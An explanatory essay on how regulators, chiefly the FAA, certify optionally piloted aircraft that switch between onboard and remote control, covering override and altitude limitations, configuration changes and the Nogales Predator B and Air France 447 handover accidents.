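# Certifying systems that can switch between human and autonomous control

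## Optionally piloted aircraft and how aircraft are approved

An optionally piloted aircraft (OPA) is one that either a pilot on board or a person elsewhere can control. It has a cockpit with working controls and the radio links and flight computers of a drone. Control can pass between the two people, sometimes mid-flight, so a regulator has to decide whether it is approving an ordinary aeroplane, a drone or something else. The same difficulty arises with cars that drive themselves until they alert the driver to take over, and with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with varying degrees of human approval.

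In the United States, inspectors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, follow an order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017). It is easy to read too much into an approval under this order. Inspectors use it to grant experimental certificates and special flight permits, which allow flying for narrow purposes. They do not use it to grant type certificates, which approve a design. The pilot in command, the person with final authority over the flight, also stays on board whenever the aircraft flies as an OPA, even while someone on the ground is steering. An aircraft that will sometimes fly empty needs a different designation, OPA/UAS. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, meaning the aircraft together with its control station, radio links and other equipment.)

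The FAA classes an OPA as a manned aircraft. It defines an unmanned aircraft as one that operates "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". An aeroplane steered from the ground is therefore still manned if a pilot in the cockpit could intervene, even if that pilot does nothing.

### Why people build them

The most common reason to make an aircraft optionally piloted is to test new systems cheaply. A single fault in a new autopilot or data link can cause the loss of a drone, but a pilot on board can take over and fly the aircraft home. The US Naval Postgraduate School flew a heavily modified Cessna Skymaster, the Pelican, as a low-cost stand-in for the Predator military drone. The Pelican also replaced the Predator in military exercises where cost, availability or FAA restrictions ruled out using a real one. The National Test Pilot School converted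 a Cessna 150, a small two-seater, to teach the flight testing of unmanned systems.

Some flights are also too long or too dangerous for a crew. An optionally piloted aircraft can make these flights with nobody on board, staying up after a pilot would need sleep, and can still carry a crew when a mission calls for human judgement on the spot. Northrop Grumman's Firebird, a surveillance aircraft, is one example.

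The remaining reason is legal. The FAA confines civil OPAs to a defined flight area only while someone is controlling them remotely, so in principle a pilot can fly an OPA by hand to a distant test range, try out the remote system there and fly it home.

Operators put a pilot on board an optionally piloted aircraft for testing and to gain legal access to airspace. They fly it without a pilot on long or dangerous missions, and only then does anyone have to show that the aircraft is safe without one.

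### Remote, automated and autonomous

Remote control, automation and autonomy are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Under remote control, a pilot outside the aircraft flies it over a radio link, and the aircraft may carry very little software. Automation means that a machine follows a plan somebody made earlier, while autonomy means that the machine chooses among actions.

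The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes automatic drones from autonomous ones in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot must step in when something happens that it wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen events by itself. EASA allows automatic drones in all three of its regulatory categories but excludes autonomous ones from the "open" category, because the checks in that category are too light to verify them.

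Competing definitions of autonomy cause trouble. The reference article *Autonomous Operations Basics* quotes a definition from ASTM International, a standards body, in which an autonomous entity has the ability and authority to work out a new course of action when it has no predefined plan. The same article gives another definition, in which an autonomous unmanned aircraft is one that does not allow a pilot to intervene. The UK's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) is close to the second definition, since it treats operations as autonomous when no remote pilot is able to intervene.

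The two definitions classify real aircraft differently. When a drone loses its radio link and flies a stored route back to base, nobody can intervene, yet the software has chosen nothing. If the software instead plans its own detour around a storm while a remote pilot watches, it is making a choice that a person can still cancel. ASTM's definition is more useful for approving aircraft, because a regulator can ask separately whether anyone can intervene in any aircraft's flight, however simple its software.

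EASA (2020) counts both remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft as subcategories of unmanned aircraft systems, so "unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. "Optionally piloted" is also narrower than it sounds. Under the FAA definition, the alternative to the pilot on board is "another individual" in another place, so software that can take over from the pilot does not by itself make an aeroplane an OPA. Regulators have had to approve aeroplanes with such software as well.

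### How a regulator approves an aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each individual aircraft. It separately certifies pilots and many of the organisations that run flights.

Approval of a design begins with the certification basis, which the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes as "the rule set" for that particular aircraft. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the basis consists of the airworthiness requirements in force on the day of the application, plus any special conditions. The FAA writes special conditions when a design has a "novel or unusual design feature" that existing rules do not adequately cover, and these must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For airships and other unconventional aircraft that have no standards of their own, the FAA can assemble a basis from the existing requirements it finds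 appropriate.

The applicant then proposes how to show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA agrees to the plan before the main testing starts. Most aircraft must also fly at least 150 hours to show that they work reliably, or 300 if they have a turbine engine of a type new to certificated aircraft. The FAA issues a type certificate, its approval of the design, if it finds that the design meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with something equally safe, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The second finding lets the FAA refuse a design with a dangerous changeover between controllers, even where no rule mentions changeovers.

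A type certificate also includes operating limitations, which set when, where and how people may use the aircraft. The regulator therefore approves a design for use in a certain way. According to the FAA, certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and amending a type certificate to cover a changed version of an existing aircraft usually takes three to five.

Anyone fitting remote controls to an existing aeroplane would normally apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that the approval covers both the new equipment and its effect on the original design. The effect is the harder part of an OPA conversion, because a remote-control unit that works on the bench may still interfere with a cockpit designed for one person at the controls. If a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the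 FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

A production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build the design in quantity, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* divides these into standard certificates, for aircraft with type certificates in the ordinary categories, and special certificates, which include experimental certificates and special flight permits.

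An experimental certificate lets an aircraft fly for listed purposes without proof that it meets the standard for a type certificate. The list in the eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* includes research and development, crew training, exhibition, market surveys, air racing and flying home-built aircraft, but not carrying freight for customers. Another listed purpose is gathering evidence for a type certificate or supplemental type certificate, so an experimental certificate is often the first step towards full approval. Certificates for research can now last up to three years; the limit was one year when the FAA wrote its 2017 order.

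The FAA restricts where experimental aircraft can fly instead of requiring proof that they are safe. Until the owner has shown that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics, test flights must stay over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. An experimental certificate for an OPA is therefore fairly weak evidence that switching control is safe in general use, because it shows only that the FAA accepted the risk in a particular place under particular limits.

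### Pilots, operators and the pilot in command

In aviation, the "operator" is the organisation or person with authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. It can be an airline or someone who owns and flies a single aeroplane. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for ASTM by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, describes how manufacturers and operators divide the work. The manufacturer designs and tests the product and gets it approved. The operator decides how to use it within the approved limits, writes the procedures and trains the crew. Pilots need their own certificates, with higher qualifications for more complex flying, and air carriers need certification as organisations.

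Safety depends partly on the design and partly on these procedures and people, and the two parts are approved separately. Automation moves some decisions, such as whether to divert around bad weather, from the operator's trained staff to the manufacturer's product. Blanks and colleagues think it logical that the operator should stay accountable for such decisions, much as an airline is responsible for maintenance that it contracts out. The comparison is limited because an airline can audit a repair shop, while Blanks and colleagues acknowledge that operators would need some insight into how the automation makes decisions.

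Each flight has one pilot in command. Under the US definition, quoted in Yodice's *Who's really in charge?*, this person has final authority and responsibility for the flight, has been designated before or during it, and holds the right ratings for the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets the pilot in command break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must afterwards send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

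A pilot in command doesn't have to handle the controls or even be in the aircraft. The eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* gives a person on the ground the same final authority over a small drone. Blanks and colleagues therefore separate control authority from command authority. An autopilot can already have control authority, and more capable software may one day do everything that the pilot at the controls now does. Command authority includes the power to depart from the rules, which US regulations give only to the pilot in command, not to the airline. Nobody has settled who or what should have command authority when no human can intervene. For that case, the UK's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* recommends moving some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator, and finds "too many unknowns" to make recommendations about the others.

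### What goes missing with the pilot

Two airliner crashes show how much a design approval can depend on assumptions about the crew. A Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. In both, flight-control software known as MCAS had wrongly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the design's earlier safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The hazard assessments had relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to such a fault, but the NTSB found that the crews did not respond that way. FAA guidance had permitted such assumptions without clear direction on how to allow for several alerts going off at once.

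The assumption failed in those aircraft even though qualified pilots were in their seats, and it cannot hold when the cockpit is empty. A remote pilot may be able to take the onboard pilot's place, but only if the link sends signs of trouble to the ground and returns the pilot's correction in time.

An aircraft's design documents show little of what is lost when the pilot is removed. Under the eCFR's definition, a type design consists of such things as drawings, specifications, materials, manufacturing processes and airworthiness limitations. An engineer who removes a pump can find it on the drawings and has to account for its absence, but the drawings don't show the crew's habit of noticing and correcting problems. Many rules use the word "pilot", and ASTM's *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (2025) covers how designers can comply with them,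 but a safety analysis can depend on a pilot even when the underlying rule doesn't mention one.

Rules for uncrewed aircraft are based on the opposite assumption, that nobody is ever on board, so neither they nor the rules for crewed aircraft fully cover an OPA. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) bases its requirements on a NATO standard that makes this assumption, and says it is "impractical to reverse this assumption". For an aircraft that carries people, DASA would expect designers to start from a code for crewed aircraft and add to it.

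US law has a precedent for aircraft with two uses, such as an aeroplane approved both for restricted work like crop spraying and in an ordinary category. Under the eCFR, the applicant must show that the aircraft meets each category's requirements when configured for that category, and that simple mechanical work can convert it from one configuration to the other. The FAA or a certificated mechanic normally has to inspect a converted aircraft before it carries paying passengers.

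That arrangement works because the aeroplane is parked when its configuration changes. A configuration is the physical and legal set-up in which an aircraft is approved to fly, and people record each change to it. A mode is defined by who or what is in control at a given moment, and it can change within seconds in flight, with no mechanic to check the result. The handover can go wrong even if the aircraft is safe in both modes, for instance when each of two pilots believes the other is flying. Is it enough for a regulator to approve each mode separately, or must it also approve the switch?

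## The US rules for optionally piloted aircraft

The FAA deals with the switch between pilots mainly by requiring a pilot on board who can immediately cancel the remote pilot's commands. It limits remote flying to places and heights where the onboard pilot should have time to act, and it sets no test for the changeover itself. Flying with nobody on board is a separate arrangement that people must set up, inspect and record on the ground.

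### History of the order

The FAA's head of aviation safety decided in 2005 that unmanned aircraft could have limited access to US airspace. The FAA issued the first version of the order on 27 March 2008, and its title covered only unmanned aircraft systems. The FAA added rules for optionally piloted aircraft in the revision of 27 October 2010. By then, developers were fitting remote controls to ordinary crewed aeroplanes.

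In that revision the FAA described two ways of controlling such an aircraft from outside the cockpit. A "safety pilot" on board could engage a data link that let a pilot at a ground station fly. Or the crew could program the flight computer before departure to take off, follow the route and land automatically, though a control station could still change the route by radio. The revision's sample limitations banned using the system during take-off and landing, so an operator bound by them could not have used the second method for the whole flight.

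The FAA revised the order in November 2011 and again in August 2013, when it created the OPA/UAS designation. Order 8130.34D replaced the 2013 text on 8 September 2017, and the FAA still lists it as active.

Some of the regulations behind the 2017 order have since changed. The Department of Transportation says a recent final rule, known as MOSAIC, amends the certificate duration, eligible purposes and operating limitations for experimental aircraft. The rule mainly concerns light-sport aircraft and took effect in stages, on 22 October 2025 and 24 July 2026, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*. PolicyRisk's *FAA Modernizes Rules for Light-Sport and Experimental Aircraft* mentions longer certificates and a new purpose for former military aircraft. An order instructs inspectors and cannot override a regulation, so anyone using the 2017 text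 now has to check its details against the newer rules.

### The three designations

An applicant can ask to fly an aircraft as a UAS, as an OPA or, if it will sometimes carry a pilot and sometimes fly empty, as an OPA/UAS. The paperwork is much the same for all three. The applicant writes a program letter, which sets out the purpose of the flights, the areas and the equipment, and a safety checklist, which explains how the aircraft works. Specialists from several FAA offices read both and question the applicant in a safety evaluation, in person or by teleconference. They then give the applicant a list of things to fix.

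Small drones can avoid some of these requirements. The FAA scores each unmanned aircraft for weight, speed, altitude and flight history, and those with low scores may skip the safety evaluation. Optionally piloted aircraft don't qualify for this exemption, whatever their size.

For an OPA/UAS, the safety evaluation must cover the aircraft with and without a pilot on board. If the applicant leaves out the unmanned configuration, the FAA may certify the aircraft only as an OPA, and the applicant must complete another evaluation before flying it unmanned. The rule matters because flights with a pilot on board can make an aircraft look more reliable than it is. For example, if a pilot corrects a small drift in heading, perhaps without thinking about it, the fault won't appear in the evidence.

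In 2013 the FAA required applicants to certify and flight-test an OPA/UAS as an OPA before flying it unmanned. The 2017 order no longer includes that sequence. A careful developer would probably follow it anyway, since a test pilot on board can rescue the aircraft.

The inspector also has to mark which operating limitations apply in which configuration. The FAA suggests one section for limitations that always apply, another for flights as an OPA and a third for unmanned flights.

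The designations also differ in how the aircraft avoids collisions. US pilots have to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, which a pilot on the ground can't do in the ordinary way. For unmanned aircraft, the FAA therefore issues a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which waives that rule and sets other precautions, such as observers on the ground or in a chase aircraft. An OPA never receives this waiver, so the pilot in its cockpit has to keep a lookout even while somebody else is flying. For an OPA/UAS, the waiver applies only during unmanned flights.

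### Certification as a system

An inspector who looked only at the aeroplane would miss half of the controls. The FAA therefore certifies the aircraft together with whatever else people need to operate it safely, including the control station and the data links. (For some drones this also means a launch rail or a recovery net.)

Aircraft in a certified system can share a control station or use more than one. Seven aircraft can share a single station, even if they are different models. One aircraft can have several models of station, such as a laptop and a hand-held backup on another radio frequency. The FAA requires the applicant to name every model in the program letter and cover each one in the safety checklist and maintenance programme.

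During the on-site inspection, the applicant shows that the link works by using the control station to switch the aircraft's lights on and off, move the control surfaces or run the engine. The inspector checks whether the station's instruments respond properly. The FAA also has inspectors check and record the station's software version, though it concedes that it is impossible to tell which version some systems are running.

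These checks establish that a remote pilot can control the aircraft, but none of them is a handover. A short demonstration flight normally follows. An applicant might well include a change of control in it, but the FAA asks only for a simple flight from the test plan. If the FAA's operations inspector chooses not to attend, there is no demonstration.

### The operating limitations

Appendix B of the order lists ten sample limitations. Inspectors attach the relevant ones to an aircraft's certificate, in addition to the usual limitations for experimental aircraft. The FAA rarely gives its reasons, but the hazard each limitation addresses is usually clear from the wording.

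The most important rule concerns the pilot. When the aircraft flies as an OPA, the FAA requires the pilot in command to be on board and to "have the ability, using normal control input forces, to immediately override" any remote or automated system. Otherwise, the pilot might see a bad command but be unable to stop it. An autopilot motor strong enough to hold the control column against an ordinary pull would break this rule, as would a design in which the pilot had to ask the ground station to release the controls.

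The FAA also restricts remote flying to approved geographical areas. The limit applies whenever the "OPA system" is engaged, meaning all the equipment, on and off the aircraft, that lets someone control it from elsewhere. With this limit, if the equipment fails in a way the pilot cannot correct, the aircraft is unlikely to be above a town or in a busy airway.

The altitude limitation requires the crew to turn the OPA system off or otherwise disable it below a set height above the ground, to protect the pilot's time to react. If a false command put an aeroplane into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute, or 100 feet a second, the pilot would have 30 seconds to notice, take over and pull out if the dive began at 3,000 feet, but only three seconds if it began at 300 feet. The FAA leaves the height blank in its sample text, and the applicant proposes a figure and justifies it during the safety evaluation.

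After successful tests above this minimum height, the operator may submit a plan for testing lower. The FAA can approve lower heights in steps until the system is allowed to take off and land the aircraft, so the hardest part of the flight is tested last, when the operator has the most evidence. If the original safety evaluation did not cover automatic take-off and landing, the FAA holds a supplementary one before allowing them.

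By default, remote flying takes place in daylight and clear weather. The FAA requires flight visibility of at least three statute miles below 10,000 feet above sea level and five miles at or above that height. The pilot on board needs to see other aircraft, and can notice an unintended bank most quickly by looking at the horizon.

The FAA can allow remote flying at night if the applicant asks for it. In that case, the FAA requires lights on every switch that disconnects the OPA system, unless the switch is on the throttle, control column or another control that the pilot holds. The pilot can find a switch on those controls by touch, but having to search for an unlit switch on a dark panel would delay the override.

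The sample limitation permits flight in cloud in a single sentence. The aircraft must be separately authorised to fly in such weather, but the FAA adds no extra condition about switches or displays. This is a little surprising, because a pilot in cloud can see what the remote pilot is doing only from the instruments.

If a software change or major modification could affect safety, the FAA requires the operator to document it and send the details to the local FAA office before flying under the certificate. The operator must then flight-test the change before using the aircraft to train crews, survey the market, give demonstrations or appear at shows. An update might, for example, alter what the aircraft does in the second after the pilot presses "disconnect", and the operator should discover that in a flight test rather than while training a crew.

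Aircraft certified for research, or for showing compliance with regulations, are exempt from the limitation on software changes. The exemption makes some sense because their flights are already tests, but their software is also likely to change more often than that of other aircraft. The FAA still requires their owners to update the safety checklist when they propose a major change in configuration or operation.

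The FAA also allows only one remote control station to operate the aircraft at a time, which prevents two stations from sending conflicting commands. It forbids one station to operate several optionally piloted aircraft at once, which keeps a remote pilot from dividing attention between aircraft or sending a command to the wrong one. The two remaining limitations concern maintenance and converting an aircraft from one configuration to the other.

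The FAA has relaxed several of these limits since 2010:

| | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | On board, with immediate override | On board, with immediate override | On board, with immediate override |
| Remote system at take-off and landing | Not allowed | Not allowed | Possible after flight tests and a safety evaluation |
| Remote system at night | Not allowed | Not allowed | Possible with lit disconnect switches |
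| Remote system in cloud | Not allowed | Not allowed | Possible with separate authorisation |
| Flying with nobody on board | Only in restricted airspace, with permission | Possible as an OPA/UAS | Possible as an OPA/UAS |

Over seven years the FAA widened the conditions in which a remote pilot may fly the aircraft, but barely changed the wording about the pilot on board. It evidently regards the override as the main safeguard and thinks it can relax the other limits as operators gain experience, provided that someone in the cockpit can still take back control.

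### Changing control and changing configuration

A handover in flight changes who is steering, but it doesn't change who is in charge. The FAA put this plainly in 2010. Whether or not the remote system is engaged, "the pilot in command will always be the pilot sitting in the aircraft". (Whether that pilot would also bear all the legal liability after an accident is a different matter.)

When the pilot is taken out of the aircraft, the pilot in command is on the ground. The FAA treats this as a change of configuration. Whenever someone converts an OPA/UAS, in either direction, they must enter the conversion in the maintenance records. The FAA then requires an inspection to establish that the aircraft is in a condition for safe operation, and a second entry recording the result.

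The hazard is an incomplete conversion between piloted and unpiloted flight. An aircraft might take off without a pilot while a cockpit switch is still set for one, or carry a pilot whose controls are disconnected. A ground inspection can catch either mistake.

Under the FAA's 2013 rule, operators could convert an aircraft by a maintenance procedure or by an operational one, such as a crew might carry out from a checklist. A maintenance provider with an FAA certificate had to inspect the aircraft after a maintenance procedure, while an operational procedure required only a record entry. Since 2017 every conversion has needed an inspection, but the inspector no longer has to be certificated. The manufacturer's authorised representatives may do the work, and for aircraft outside the ordinary maintenance rules the FAA only encourages operators to use certificated mechanics. These requirements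 are looser than the inspection rule for a crop-spraying aeroplane converted to carry paying passengers.

The maintenance records should therefore show, for any flight, whether the pilot in command was in the cockpit or at the control station. The FAA's limitations do not require anyone to log a handover in flight, so after an accident investigators would have to use recorded data or ask the people involved to work out who was steering at a given minute.

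### What the FAA asks about the switch

In the Appendix D safety checklist, the FAA asks applicants how the crew will change between manual and automated flight, and at what points in the flight. It also asks what indication "the pilot will have that he/she is in control of the aircraft". For optionally piloted aircraft, it asks how the crew will engage and disengage the remote-control equipment on the ground and in the air.

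These are sensible questions, and the one about indications deals directly with mode confusion, a person's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in. But that question is slightly ambiguous, because it mentions only one pilot and an OPA has two. An applicant could describe a green light at the remote station and leave out what the pilot on board sees. The dangerous cases are when both pilots have an indication of being in control, so they may work against each other, or when neither does, so nobody may be flying the aircraft.

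Other items in the checklist relate less directly to the switch. The FAA asks whether an intercom connects the pilots and the rest of the crew, and what they will do if it fails. It also asks about crew training, how the aircraft displays radio signal strength, what level counts as critically weak, and what happens when the link is lost. A lost link may be only a nuisance with a pilot on board, but when the same aircraft flies empty, it triggers a programmed procedure that must work correctly.

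Outside restricted airspace and similar military areas, the FAA also forbids unmanned aircraft from flying a fixed program that the pilot cannot alter. Unless the link is lost, the pilot must be able to change the aircraft's speed, height, heading or route. An OPA/UAS with no pilot aboard is therefore still supposed to have a person in control, and an autonomous mode that shut out the remote pilot would be illegal in most airspace.

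### Opting out

An owner can avoid a safety evaluation, but the FAA then requires the owner to remove any onboard equipment that lets a remote station control the aircraft. Without that equipment, the aircraft can no longer hold a certificate or fly as an OPA.

Switching the equipment off is not enough to opt out, although it is enough for an approved OPA that descends below its altitude floor. The difference is reasonable because the FAA has examined the approved aircraft's disconnect switch and knows, at least from the applicant's description, what it does. If nobody has evaluated the equipment, the FAA has no grounds for believing that the switch fully disables it. An inspector can also easily see whether equipment has been removed, but cannot tell whether someone will later reconnect equipment left on board.

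In 2013 the FAA told owners who opted out to remove all "UAS-related equipment". The 2017 wording is narrower, so an owner could presumably keep a transmitter that only sends flight data to the ground.

### One aircraft on two days

Suppose a company has converted a single-engined aeroplane and holds a research certificate for it as an OPA/UAS. The FAA has approved remote flying over an area of thinly populated land, with a minimum altitude of 2,000 feet.

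On the first day, a pilot takes off by hand with the remote system off and climbs to 4,000 feet inside the approved area. It is daytime, and visibility is ten miles, above the required three. The pilot engages the system, and a colleague at the control station starts flying the aircraft. The pilot on board is still in command and keeps watching for other aircraft.

After twenty minutes, the remote pilot starts a turn that would take the aeroplane out of the area. The pilot on board moves the control column the other way. The aeroplane must respond immediately to ordinary force on the column, without approval from the control station. The pilot on board then disengages the system, descends through 2,000 feet and lands by hand. Control has changed hands twice in the air, and the FAA's limitations don't require a record of either change.

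On the second day the company wants to fly the aeroplane with no one aboard. A technician converts it to the unmanned configuration and enters this in the maintenance records. An authorised colleague then inspects it and signs another entry. The registration, airworthiness certificate and manuals move to the control station because the FAA wants them with the pilot in command, who is now the remote pilot. The waiver from the ordinary collision-avoidance rule also takes effect.

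The limitations also change. The 2,000-foot floor cannot apply to an aeroplane that has to take off empty, which is why the inspector must mark each limitation with its configuration. The FAA's standard limits for unmanned aircraft apply instead. The flight must normally take place by day and within sight of the pilot or an observer, and the aeroplane must return to base if the crew members lose two-way contact with one another.

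If the company later wanted to show the aeroplane to customers, the FAA would have to add market survey to the purposes on the aeroplane's certificate. The company would then have to report and flight-test any relevant software change before a demonstration. This limitation did not require it to do so while the aeroplane was only a research aircraft.

### Limits of the regime

Approval under the order is experimental, and the order allows special flight permits only for testing newly built aircraft. In 2017 the FAA added "showing compliance" with regulations to the permitted purposes, to help applicants gather evidence for type certification. A company that wants to carry freight in an automated Cessna Caravan, for instance, needs type certification, not just experimental approval.

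The evidence about the switch is also largely the applicant's own account. The FAA's specialists can question it, and a good specialist will no doubt find the weak points, but the order gives them no standard for judging the answers. The FAA has also weakened the checklist requirement. In 2013 it wrote that applicants "must" provide a checklist, but in 2017 it wrote that they "should", which it defined as a recommendation. The practical effect may be small, because the safety evaluation is still compulsory and an applicant without a checklist would have little to present at it.

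More seriously, the FAA sets no numerical standards for switching control. It specifies visibility in miles, but it does not define "immediately" in seconds or "normal control input forces" in pounds. It also sets no maximum failure rate for the disconnect and no minimum number of test handovers, so an applicant could meet the override rule with one successful demonstration. This is probably good enough for a few experimental aircraft over empty land, and a fixed number might have been wrong for many designs. But one demonstration would be weak evidence for allowing routine flights over cities.

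The override rule also covers only what the pilot is able to do. A pilot who has watched a remote colleague fly faultlessly for two hours may take several seconds to notice a problem. The FAA's altitude floor allows for this delay only if the applicant assumed a slow reaction when choosing the height. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that assumptions about pilots' reactions can fail badly.

When an OPA/UAS flies with no one aboard, nobody can override the controls from the cockpit, so the crew on the ground must notice and correct a bad handover between two control stations. The FAA's sample limitations for unmanned aircraft allow only one station to have control at a time, but they do not specify how one station should pass control to another or what the crew must check first.

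## The Predator B crash at Nogales and the hazards of changing control

A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 because its pilot moved control from one ground console to another without first matching their levers. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew the aircraft, which had a 66-foot wingspan, along the southern US border. It never carried a pilot and so was not an OPA, but an OPA/UAS flying with no one aboard may go through the same kind of handover. The crash was the NTSB's first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident, and data recorded in the control station let it time the handover to the second.

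### The crash

The pilot and the camera operator sat side by side in a control station at Libby Army Airfield, at two almost identical consoles. Either console could fly the aircraft, so the crew had a spare if one failed. But this meant some levers had two functions. On the console flying the aircraft, the "condition lever" controlled the engine. The forward position let fuel flow, the middle position shut it off, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

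The consoles were unreliable. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a log in the control station listed 16 "lockups" (frozen screens) since December 2005. On the evening of the flight, the pilot's console could not connect to the aircraft, and take-off was nearly two hours late. On the advice of the manufacturer, General Atomics, a technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, and both then worked. Nobody had found the cause, so the swap may only have moved the fault to the backup.

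The pilot on duty, a General Atomics employee, had flown the simpler Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27. The Predator A's console has no condition lever. The pilot had not completed five training events, including handovers on the ground and in the air. A CBP official who was still in training had verbally approved the pilot anyway, on the condition that an instructor was in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar building across the ramp.

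The pilot took over from a colleague at 03:00. Soon after, the lower screen on the pilot's console went blank, then came back with data that had stopped updating. The pilot decided to fly from the camera console, and the camera operator left the room.

The emergency checklist for this switch has five items. The first two are to check the stability system and the ignition, and the other three are to match the levers. The pilot reported checking the first two but being in a hurry and not using the list. The list also calls for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. CBP expected the technician to act as the second pilot, but the technician did not.

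At 03:32:57 control passed to the camera console. Its lever was still in the middle, so the fuel valve closed, and an engine-out warning appeared four seconds later. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's head-up display showed no engine data, because camera operators don't use it. The warning was on another screen, which showed several warnings without ranking them by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the system used one tone for every fault, and the technician took it for a lost satellite connection.

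The pilot could not tell whether the camera console had frozen too. It was working, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart it. Instead, the crew cut the radio link by switching off the ground transmitter. The pilot and the technician gave different accounts of who decided to do this. A Predator B that loses its link flies a stored route by itself, and the crew were counting on it to climb and follow that route until they could reconnect.

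Without an engine, the aircraft could not climb. It was already running on its battery and, to save power, had shut down its satellite link and its transponder, which reports its identity and height to air traffic control. The automatic ignition needed the satellite link, so it could not restart the engine. The aircraft glided below the control station's line of sight, where the radio could not reach it, and hit a desert hillside at about 03:50. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

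Air traffic controllers did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, CBP had changed the stored route without telling the controllers, who expected the aircraft to fly home as it had after earlier losses of link. The pilot reported the lost link but not the descent, and nobody declared an emergency. The manager of the control centre later said he had not thought the crash qualified as an aircraft accident, because no one had boarded the aircraft.

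### Cause and recommendations

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor whom CBP had required. The contributing factors it listed were repeated lockups that nobody had resolved, General Atomics' inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate supervision of the programme.

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP. It wanted CBP to have General Atomics modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident and so that warnings were ranked by urgency. It also asked for a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure and a way to restart the engine when the aircraft is out of sight of the control station. Its other recommendations included better emergency training, a backup pilot within reach, and stored routes that avoid populated places.

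The five recommendations to the FAA included requiring operators to report all incidents and malfunctions affecting safety. CBP's flights were "public" operations, which the FAA has little authority to oversee, so CBP was acting as its own regulator. CBP had been unable to certify that the aircraft was airworthy, but the FAA temporarily waived that requirement, partly for national security reasons, and let the flights go ahead. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's chairman, asked in a press release (NTSB, 2007) why anyone had put up with lockups that "would never be tolerated in the cockpit of a manned aircraft".

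### Air France 447

Unlike the change of control at Nogales, which a pilot chose to make, the one on Air France flight 447 happened automatically. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain on a rest break. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and one of the co-pilots said "I have the controls". The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

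Very little was wrong with the aircraft, and the left-hand display showed an incorrect airspeed for only 29 seconds. But within ten seconds the co-pilot flying it had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. In less than a minute it had left the range of speeds and heights at which it could keep flying. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and it stayed stalled until it hit the sea.

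The loss of airspeed data had also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. In its "normal law", the A330's flight-control software prevents a stall. Without valid speed readings, the software reverted to an "alternate law" that lacks this protection. The other co-pilot read out the change from a display. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what the change meant, and may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

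The warnings added to the confusion. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, even though the aircraft was by then more deeply stalled. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, correctly, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. The captain had returned to the cockpit just as the continuous alarm ended, and nobody there ever identified the stall.

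### Six hazards of a handover

The hazard behind the Nogales crash was a mismatch between the control positions at the station giving up control and those at the station receiving it. A similar mismatch had occurred in July 2004, when the crew of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, switched consoles with a fuel control in the wrong position. The engine shut down, but the crew restarted it. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs quotes a pilot who saw the same problem during ground checks. The aircraft was idling with its parking brake on when control passed to a station with the brake off and the power at 80%, and it jumped its chocks.

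Software settings can be just as dangerous, and harder to see. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, describes a US Army crew whose Shadow drone was damaged on landing. The crew sent it a command to stop its engine, but the command never arrived because the drone's antenna had broken. The control station's software kept the command pending. When the same station took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the command and crashed.

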